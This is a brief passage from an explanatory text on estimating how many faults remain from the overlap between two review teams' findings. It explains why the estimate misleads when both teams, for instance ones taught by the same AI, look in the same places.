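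The estimate fails if the teams look in the same places. If nine faults were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of about 13, the number the teams had already found between them, so they would conclude that almost none were left. Two teams that had learned from the same AI what a suspicious case looks like could easily get that result, however many faults remained.
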